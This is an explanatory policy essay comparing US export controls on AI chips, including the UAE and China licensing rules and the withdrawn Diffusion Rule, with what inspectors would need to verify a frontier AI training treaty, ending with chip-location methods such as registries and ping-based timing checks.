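# Preventing AI chip diversion and verifying frontier AI training: how much of one job carries over to the other

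## Two different questions about the same chips

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, tries to keep the most powerful ones out of China and away from the Chinese military, and it needs ways to check that they have not ended up there.

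Some researchers also want governments to agree on limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They worry that people could lose control of these models or use them to build weapons of mass destruction more easily. Here, an AI safety treaty means an agreement that would limit the training of frontier models or set conditions on it. None is in force as of December 2026. If states sign one, they will want to check on each other, probably starting with the same chips that BIS worries about now. How much of BIS's work they could reuse depends on what they need to find out.

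### Why both jobs start with the chips

AI developers need algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate, but computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, lists five reasons for checking AI through its computing power. Frontier developers cannot do without it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large quantities of it sit in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily than code. Sellers can withhold it, and inspectors can measure it. Few firms control its supply, and TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

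Training uses a lot of electricity, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer chips as a basis for verification because so many other things run on electricity. They make this case in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others.

Frontier training also takes many chips, which makes it expensive and hard to do quietly. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 of the older A100s for GPT-4, and xAI had 100,000 H100s in a single cluster in Memphis by July 2024. The Chinese firm DeepSeek used only 2,048 H800s for its V3 model. Erben and colleagues attribute this to clever optimisation and do not take it as a sign that clusters are shrinking.

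### Training, inference and compute

Training builds or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Companies train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns in an enormous body of text. Through reinforcement learning, it then learns to do things such as solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests.

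Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the *Summary* of ways to verify an AI treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building powerful AI under current conditions. So an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre still doesn't know whether they are training AI or running it.

Compute is the total amount of calculation. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Erben and colleagues give the standard way to work it out from the hardware:

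compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

The share matters because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. For language models it usually falls between 20% and 60%. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days and achieves 40%. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

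100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An export record can supply the first two factors, the number and type of chips, but not the other two. Somebody who knew only that the company owned 100,000 H100s and had been using them for 100 days could only narrow the total to between 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 5.2 × 10²⁶. Without knowing the number of days, they could not estimate the total at all.

The units differ in the same way. American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is roughly 16,000 at 16 bits. A chip has the same TPP whether or not anyone uses it. Rules on training instead use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which some duty applies. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model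 has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector can also estimate training compute from the model, without looking at the hardware. Erben and colleagues estimate about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model with two trillion active parameters would train on about 29 trillion tokens with the compute budget in the example. The inspector can then check whether the model-based estimate agrees with the one from the hardware.

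Compute is a rough and increasingly unreliable guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP. The next day, in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rest on compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to build dangerous models.

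The formula makes that worry less pressing. At 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP still keeps 100,000 H100s busy for 29 days, or 10,000 of them for more than nine months. But the worry is broadly justified. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute could hold indefinitely, and they see verification mainly as a way to watch the newest models while others prepare defences.

### One training run, seen by two inspectors

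A company could buy the 100,000 chips with every permission it needs and install them in the data centre named on the paperwork, in a country that American rules treat as safe. It could keep them there, let nobody else use them, and then train its very large model on them.

An export controller wants to know whether diversion has occurred, meaning that an exported chip, or access to it, has moved to a place, user or use that the licence or rule forbids. No diversion has happened here, so the controller can close the file.

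A treaty inspector wants to know how people used chips they were entitled to have. Suppose a treaty capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP unless the developer first showed that the model was safe. The approved company has trained at three and a half times the cap. If it also skipped the safety work, it may have committed the most serious violation the treaty defines.

An export violation can also fall outside a treaty on AI training. Suppose a few hundred H100s reach a Chinese university through a shell company, and the university uses them to forecast the weather. That clearly violates export controls, but a treaty inspector would probably never hear of it, because proposals such as that of Baker and colleagues concern thousands of chips working for months. And if China had joined the treaty and declared a large cluster in Shanghai, the cluster's location would break no treaty rule, even if BIS objected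 to it.

The two jobs also cover different countries and chips. Export controllers separate buyers they trust from buyers they don't. A treaty binds every country that signs, including the one that wrote the export rules, because states may be unwilling to hold back their own developers if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same. Verifiers therefore have to track many chips that export controllers have no reason to follow. Nvidia needs no export licence to sell chips to a data centre in Memphis, and the chips that China makes for itself don't appear in American sales records.

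Remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country over a network, brings the two jobs a little closer together. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that renting chips from a cloud provider is now the easiest option for buyers whom the controls shut out. It argues that restricting such rentals would turn export control from blocking shipments into managing how people accumulate and use computing power over time. That is much closer to a treaty inspector's work. Even so, the controller would be checking who rents chips, which would not cover the approved company because it doesn't rent any.

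### What each side checks

Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report with co-authors for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines verification as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. The report divides it into three kinds:

- End-location verification establishes that chips stay in the places or countries where they may be. Inspectors can visit, ask for a video tour, or time how fast a chip answers signals from servers at known places.
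- End-user verification establishes that whoever buys the chips or gets access to them is legitimate. Exporters can search company filings for hidden owners.
- End-use verification establishes that nobody puts the computing power to a prohibited purpose. Exporters can compare the use a customer declares with public records of the customer's business.

The approved company passes all three checks, including the last, whose name suggests that it would catch the training run. That check works as its designers intended when the exporter looks the company up, finds an AI developer that says it will develop AI, and is satisfied.

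Proposed treaties would regulate three things: training compute, model capabilities and safety practices. A rule on compute might forbid training runs above some number of FLOP. Baker and colleagues' example of a rule on capabilities is mandatory testing of how much a new model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. Rules on safety practices could require developers to filter user inputs, check the model's outputs or exclude certain material from its training data. MIRI adds the safety case, a structured and well-evidenced argument that a particular use of AI is safe, which airlines and makers of medical devices already have to produce.

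A treaty inspector still has to locate chips first, because nobody can check what a chip is doing without finding it. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the full report behind MIRI's summary, covers where chips are before it covers whether known chips are doing a large training run and whether the results of model tests are authentic.

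| | Chip export control | AI safety treaty (none in force) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a violation | A chip, or access to it, reaches a forbidden place, user or use | A developer exceeds the agreed compute, releases a model that fails the agreed tests, or skips an agreed safety practice |
| Whom the checkers watch | Buyers abroad and the middlemen who supply them | Large operators in every member state, including the states that wrote the rules |
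| Who does the checking | BIS, the exporter, or perhaps in future an accredited private auditor | An international body, or the member states checking each other |
| What evidence settles it | The chip's position, inspections, sales and ownership records | Records of what the chips computed, the model itself, its test results, and good grounds for thinking that no large cluster is missing |

The last row leaves out a problem of secrecy. Baker and colleagues observe that a list of who owns which data centres is of little use to competitors, whereas a full account of how a company used them would include its model, data and code. Those are an AI developer's most valuable assets. Under most proposals a treaty inspector would need them, while an export controller usually does not.

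The two jobs also need different degrees of certainty. Avellar considers an export check worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even though some smugglers will still get through. Each chip that BIS keeps out of the wrong hands is a gain. Baker and colleagues set a harder test for treaty verification, which should work even against a state determined to hide what it is doing. One concealed training run could be enough to defeat the agreement, so catching most of them may not be enough.

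Drafters would also have to agree on what to count. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to separate the work at AI companies that advances capabilities from the work that does not, so that a limit could apply only to the former. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss capability work, and they concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. Training and inference are also hard to separate. Erben and colleagues note that some newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computation, and that models can generate training text for other models. An export controller can ignore these distinctions, because who holds the chips doesn't depend on what they are used for.

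### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar difficulty more than thirty years ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, and it used to concentrate on the material and sites that states had declared. In 1991, the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq (US Department of Energy, 2021). Two years later, it began to strengthen its methods to verify "not only the correctness but also the completeness" of what a state declares (IAEA, 2022). Its board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspectors should verify both.

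A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything it should. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares checking correctness to auditing a bank. Inspectors compare the facility's books with the state's reports, then count, weigh and measure the material to confirm that it is there. Completeness is harder to check because inspectors are looking for things that nobody has declared. They take environmental samples, which can pick up traces of undeclared work, and compare declarations with outside information. An article in the IAEA's bulletin concluded that inspectors cannot check completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state.

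Another term in the glossary, misuse, fits the approved company well. Its example is a reactor under safeguards whose operator secretly inserts undeclared uranium targets, irradiates them, and removes them with plutonium in them. The reactor has not moved, and all the declared fuel can still be in place. A data centre that runs an undeclared training job is in much the same position.

Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and adapted it to AI. Their version separates four ways in which the approved company could break the cap:

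- It declares the run but puts the figure at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The declaration is incorrect.
- It declares the true figure and hopes that nobody notices the missing safety approval. The declaration is correct and complete, and the company is still in breach.
- It declares the data centre, says that the chips answer customers' requests, and leaves out the training. The declaration is incomplete about use.
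- It trains the model in another data centre that appears on no list. The declaration is incomplete about sites.

Export records help detect the last of these. They show how many chips went to a country, and if fewer chips are declared than were sold, inspectors have a reason to start looking. For the other three, inspectors need evidence from inside a data centre whose location they already know. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat picks the route with the least risk of getting caught, so a treaty that tracked chips very well but never checked what they computed would leave this company with three good ways to cheat.

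## What current chip deals and export rules require

The approved company in the example above had every permission it needed. The promises a real company must make to get those permissions depend mostly on where it is and who owns it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), for example, went in fourteen months from a general agreement with Washington to a list of named buyers who can receive the most advanced American chips without a licence.

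### The UAE and Saudi authorisations

The American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, describes the framework as a deal to ensure "robust U.S.-UAE cooperation in critical technologies". That description includes no duties for either side.

In the same month, a group of companies announced Stargate UAE, a cluster of AI chips that will draw a gigawatt of power. According to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a notice on the UAE president's website, the Emirati company G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026.

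Nvidia still needed the US government's permission to ship. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, added that BIS was "engaging" with both companies about the requirements and would monitor compliance. Outsiders can't tell from this what the companies must report, or how often. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, tied the approval to the partnership announced in May and to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories.

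Either company's allowance is big enough for frontier training. Running at 40% of an H100's peak speed, 35,000 chips would take 83 days to do 10²⁶ FLOP, and a GB300 is considerably faster than an H100. The conditions that Commerce announced neither limit training runs of that size nor require the companies to declare them.

### G42's own controls

G42 says it will keep the chips inside its "Regulated Technology Environment". In a November 2025 press release (Medianet, 2025), the company described this as a compliance framework it had pioneered, "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines. The wording does not make clear who approved it. Cisco, the American networking company that puts the technology together, says it is meant to protect the computing infrastructure and prevent unauthorised access and transfer.

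G42 has also announced plans to build a further assurance framework on top of its Regulated Technology Environment. The framework would verify where the hardware is and that G42 physically controls it, show continuously how G42 has deployed it and for what authorised use, and give regulators a regular channel to the company. *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, from Middle East AI News, reports that the framework is also meant to provide assurance about the integrity, origin and "authorised application" of the AI workloads on G42's machines. (Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.) The same article says the Regulated Technology Environment follows principles from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the US standards agency NIST maintains for federal computer systems.

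That last aim comes closest to what a treaty inspector would want, because someone who can tell which job is running on which chips, and whether it is authorised, already has much of the information needed to spot a large training run. But G42 uses "authorised" to mean permitted under export rules, and a frontier training run by an approved customer would normally qualify. G42 would also be checking its own compliance. Under a treaty, it would be the operator (the party that runs the inspected data centre), and the verifier (the outside party doing the inspecting) would have to assume that the operator might lie. G42's records could still help the verifier if someone independent could test them against the hardware.

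### Licence-free chips for named buyers in the UAE

A BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. BIS uses these groups to determine which exports need a licence. Group D contains countries that raise particular concerns, such as chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missiles (D:4), and D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. Group A:5 contains close partners.

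For AI chips, that move alone would have ended the need for a licence. A worldwide licence requirement was on the books, but BIS was enforcing it only for countries in D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, another group of partners. It also enforced it for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operated. Holland & Knight (2026) describe BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 that confirmed this last point. So BIS wrote a chip licence requirement for the UAE back into the rules by name, and then exempted three sets of recipients:

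- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The exemption also does not apply if the final recipient of the chips, or any end user, is not on the list.

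G42 and Core42's approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply again. Morrison Foerster, in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026), interprets this as a requirement to move their headquarters to the United States. The same chips would stay in the same buildings, possibly doing the same work, but the move would change which government has the most direct power over their owner, which matters a great deal for export control.

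Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The officials weigh American security and foreign policy interests, which BIS says include the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". Listed companies must still follow the separate rules against weapons-related and other forbidden end uses.

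BIS does not expect chips sent to the UAE to be diverted, because the country runs its own trade controls, which cover goods in transit as well as imports, and because BIS keeps an Export Control Officer there. This American official works with Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods and stop smuggling networks from exploiting the country's new status. Morrison Foerster interprets the officer and this cooperation as BIS's response to concerns about diversion. The officer checks whether goods have been diverted, but BIS has assigned nobody in the UAE to check how much computing went into a model.

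The rule also reduces the information that reaches BIS in advance. The bureau expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods the rule covers. That may be reasonable for export control, since officials have decided which companies they trust. For a treaty, the rule would remove paperwork for the wrong companies, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are among the developers whose training runs an inspector would most want to see. The list also includes Apple but leaves out Anthropic, which trains some of the strongest models, so it doesn't match the set of frontier developers.

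### H200s for China

BIS requires much more for exports to China. Before 2026, its default was to refuse licences for advanced AI chips going there. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the H200 and similar chips could go to China. Since BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026, officials have judged applications for these chips case by case.

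To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H200 qualifies, with a TPP of roughly 16,000, about the same as an H100. A GB300 does not, so G42 may buy chips that BIS would still expect to refuse a Chinese buyer.

The exporter has to certify a long list of things, several of which it can only learn from the buyer:

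- The sales will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will add up to no more than half of the computing power that the same product has supplied to customers in the United States.
- The chips are not for military use or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and no forbidden party will get remote access to them.
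- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has sent BIS a description of how.
- BIS has a list of intended cloud customers who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent company is.
- The exporter has described the physical security at the buyer's site.
- An independent American laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the country.

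BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certificates by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It can check the volume cap without site visits, because the exporter must report how many units it has sold in the United States and the cap is half that number.

The ceiling on chip sales to China depends on how many chips American customers buy. If they had bought a million H200s, Chinese buyers could receive 500,000. One operator holding all 500,000 could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days at 40% of peak speed. Each further sale in the United States would raise the ceiling, regardless of how Chinese developers used the chips they already had.

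The laboratory test is the most independent check in any of these arrangements. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in the buyer, the seller or anyone else in the deal. It confirms that the chips' speed, memory and connections to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application, and it can do this by testing a sample from each batch. Chips entering the United States for testing would presumably be subject to a 25% tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

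A treaty inspector could use some of this information. The exporter knows how many chips it has sold and the laboratory confirms their speed, which gives the first two factors in the compute formula. The application must also state the chip's peak power consumption, which would help an inspector with access to a data centre's electricity meter judge how heavily the chips were being used.

The rule also treats the same buyer differently depending on where it puts the chips. A Chinese company can have its application for H200s in Shanghai considered on its merits, but BIS still has a presumption of denial if the chips are for a data centre in Malaysia. That makes sense for an export controller who wants chips to leave the United States under a licence with all these certificates attached, but the two clusters would matter equally for a treaty.

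### A condition on trained models

One paragraph of the January rule also covers models trained on the chips, where the buyer rents out computing power. The exporter must verify that neither the cloud provider nor its customers will transfer the weights of these models to an end user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS authorises it. Weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The provider and its customers must also not give forbidden parties, such as military users, remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

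These promises cover who gets a model. A cloud customer could keep all of them while training a very dangerous model, at any scale and on any data, as long as the model went only to disclosed users.

The promises would be difficult to check because BIS would have to show that a particular set of weights was trained on particular H200s and not on nearby Huawei chips. Physical security and customer screening don't provide that evidence. An inspector would need records tying a training job to the hardware that ran it, and a treaty inspector would need the same records to check a declared training run. If BIS ever enforced these promises seriously, it would have to develop methods that treaty inspectors could also use.

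The paragraph also fits poorly with the practice of many Chinese developers, who often publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop a cloud customer from doing so without authorisation, because most of the people downloading the model would not be on any licence. BIS does not discuss published weights in its explanation of the rule, so it's hard to know whether it intended this.

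### Five more countries

Since 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Before then, a company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent could buy these chips without BIS enforcing any licence requirement. BIS considers the five countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. The rule also restricts data centres anywhere that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

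Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that Commerce issued the regulation as an "interim final" rule, which let it skip the usual advance notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. According to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Following an executive order, "Super Intelligence" is the government's new official term for AI in general, not just especially capable systems.

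American companies are again exempt. A buyer needs no licence in the five countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and someone files the required reports. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explain that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. So if the approved company from the earlier example is American, it could put its 100,000 H100s in Malaysia and begin its run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the seller would have to file the reports.

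BIS also threatens to punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports, downgrading their status in the export control system, or banning particular companies. This gives the five countries a reason to police chips on their own territory, which would help anyone who later wanted an accurate count of the chips and their locations. Washington can make such threats because other countries want its chips. It would have less leverage in a treaty with China, which makes some of its own.

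### What the rules ask about models

The contribution of these texts to a treaty on frontier training is small once the question moves from chips to models.

Current chip deals and export rules set no compute threshold for training runs, and they do not require anyone to declare a run or keep a record of it for inspectors. The January rule restricts who may receive a model's weights after training. BIS says it issued the November rule partly to stop companies in countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models, which could help with weapons or cyberattacks. But the new country licences depend on the destination and the buyer's nationality, so an exporter needs one even if the chips will never be used for training.

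Current chip deals and export rules contain no requirements about model capabilities. Under them, a developer in the UAE, Malaysia or China does not have to find out whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

The deals and rules also don't require safety testing of AI models. The test of "technical capabilities" in the January rule is a laboratory's test of the chips. The recurring security conditions protect hardware and access to it, so a data centre could meet all of them while its tenant released a model without any safety evaluation.

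There is a case for making model testing a condition of chip sales, because a buyer who badly wants chips will agree to a lot. It would still be an odd condition, especially for buyers who will only run other people's models. No government has used its leverage over buyers for model safety in the arrangements above.

### The rule that counted training compute

BIS once wrote a rule that depended on how much computing had gone into a model. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), it divided countries into three tiers, with no licence needed for the first, a presumption of approval for the second, and a presumption of refusal for the third, which included China.

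BIS created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025).

The approved company's model took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the company kept the weights private, the rule would have made them a controlled item, and sending them to a data centre abroad could have required a licence. Somebody would then have had to work out the training compute, which is the quantity a treaty with a compute threshold would need. This is the closest American export control has come to the treaty question.

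The export control on model weights applied when the weights crossed a border, and the training itself needed no permission. A company could have trained a model in Memphis, skipped every safety test, and served it to customers around the world from American computers without exporting the weights. Exporters normally classify their own goods, so the compute figure would have come from the developer. BIS would have needed some way to detect a developer who falsely reported 9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under the 10²⁶ threshold.

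The threshold would also have aged badly. By Kaplan's account of their training compute, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have escaped it.

According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS intended to give countries and companies that accepted "safety and security mitigations" access to the best American models and to chip clusters large enough to train them. The obligations that Hogan Lovells lists for approved data centres are baseline security obligations, so the arrangement is less like a treaty on frontier AI than the mention of safety suggests.

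The rule was never enforced. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies had to judge for themselves how far to follow it. Pillsbury, another law firm, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's chief auditor in November 2025 whether the press release announcing the change counted as a rule.

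BIS's November 2026 rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule kept both an exception for chip manufacturing and BIS's worldwide claim of authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. It deleted category 4E091, which contained the compute threshold for model weights.

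## Establishing where the chips are

With the compute threshold gone, American export rules depend almost entirely on where chips are and who holds them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explained in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know even where chips end up after the first export.

By one estimate, smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner compares their combined computing power to that of one or two of the best AI supercomputers of early 2026.

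The estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and news reports have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which gives a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to guess at the rest. Suppose the known schemes added up to 100,000 chips. If investigators had found half of all smuggling, the total would be 200,000, and if they had found a tenth, it would be a million. Feldgoise says nobody knows which of these is closer.

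The way companies sell chips helps smugglers. Most chips are made outside the United States, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will run it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to identify likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report of a scheme that sent more than 8,000 chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

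### Declarations and a chip registry

The cheapest check is to ask the owner where the chips are. The answer is worth little alone, since a smuggler can lie, but it becomes useful once an inspector can compare it with a record that someone other than the owner made.

A chip registry is a standing collection of such records. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, it might hold each chip's serial number, the company that bought it, and the country or site where it runs. Mobile phone networks have something similar. Every phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone listed as stolen.

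BIS could build a registry from sales notices. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to make companies notify it whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled AI chip. If a distributor in Malaysia reported selling 2,000 chips to a local cloud company that declared only 1,200, BIS would know that 800 chips were unaccounted for and which two companies to question.

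But a registry fails if both parties to a sale lie. The cloud company might be a shell that confirms receiving all 2,000 chips, reports that they are in a real building, and ships them to Shenzhen. The records would still match, so BIS needs evidence from the chips themselves.

### Timing a chip's reply

GPS seems the obvious answer, but it works badly indoors, and IAPS puts the cost of faking a GPS signal at as little as $200. Methods that infer a position from nearby Wi-Fi routers or internet addresses also depend on signals that the owner can manipulate. Delay-based location verification, which CSET calls ping-based, relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works like this:

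1. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key, and the verifier knows the matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which confirms that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key and that nobody had prepared it in advance.
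5. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance, then repeats the test from other landmarks to narrow the area.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 3 ms, the signal has travelled at most 600 km, out and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the landmark:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × 3 ms ÷ 2 = 300 km

The chip is probably much closer than that. Cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. Each of these makes the reply later, so the circle can be too large but never too small.

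The method is hard to cheat because a chip's owner can easily delay its reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. The owner of a chip in Shenzhen, for example, cannot make its reply reach Singapore in 3 ms. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is weak evidence that it is far away, since the owner may have delayed it.

How useful the circle is depends on which borders are nearby. A 300 km circle around Singapore comfortably excludes China but includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so it can't show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a landmark in the city within about 1.4 ms to show that it wasn't in China.

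CSET considers an accuracy of about 20 miles the best possible, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a reply time of about a third of a millisecond and is too coarse to distinguish two neighbouring data centres. IAPS gives a range of about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions.

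IAPS warns that an adversary could use private "dark" fibre, which avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. This would fool a verifier who assumed ordinary internet speeds, but not one who used the physical speed limit of fibre. Microwave links are faster than fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would draw a circle with a 450 km radius for a 3 ms reply.

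Stealing the key is a more serious attack. If someone extracts it from a chip in Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Singapore can sign on the chip's behalf, and the timing will look as if the chip were in Singapore. The method is therefore only as secure as the key inside the chip. IAPS thinks that delay-based checks would deter most smugglers but that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate them.

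The method also cannot locate a chip that doesn't reply. The chip may be in a crate or warehouse, switched off, broken, or running on a network with no outside connection. Avellar points out that this leaves shipping and storage, where much smuggling happens, largely uncovered. With a registry, BIS can at least notice when chips fail to reply. If 2,000 chips should have started replying in March and 800 haven't by June, an inspector has a reason to visit.

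Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years.

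Voltgrid News adds that the signed reports the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. G42's GB300s are Blackwell chips, but the H100 and H200 are older. The tool would therefore help least with the H200s that BIS may now license for China and with the approved company's 100,000 H100s.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) assesses whether this method and its alternatives are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections passed. The report then simulates more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections.

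They recommend a central ping-based system, with inspections to follow up leads. One body would know where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent third party would run the landmark servers. BIS would first let companies choose their own methods and decide later whether to mandate one. CSET expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings and that policymakers have given them too little attention.

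### Video tours and site visits

An inspector can view the chips by video call, telling an employee with a camera where to walk and which rack to open. This costs much less than flying to the site, but the operator controls everything in front of the camera. The operator could show a different building or, as Avellar warns, generate the video with AI. Unpredictable instructions make such deception harder but don't rule it out, and CSET rated video inspections as not secure enough.

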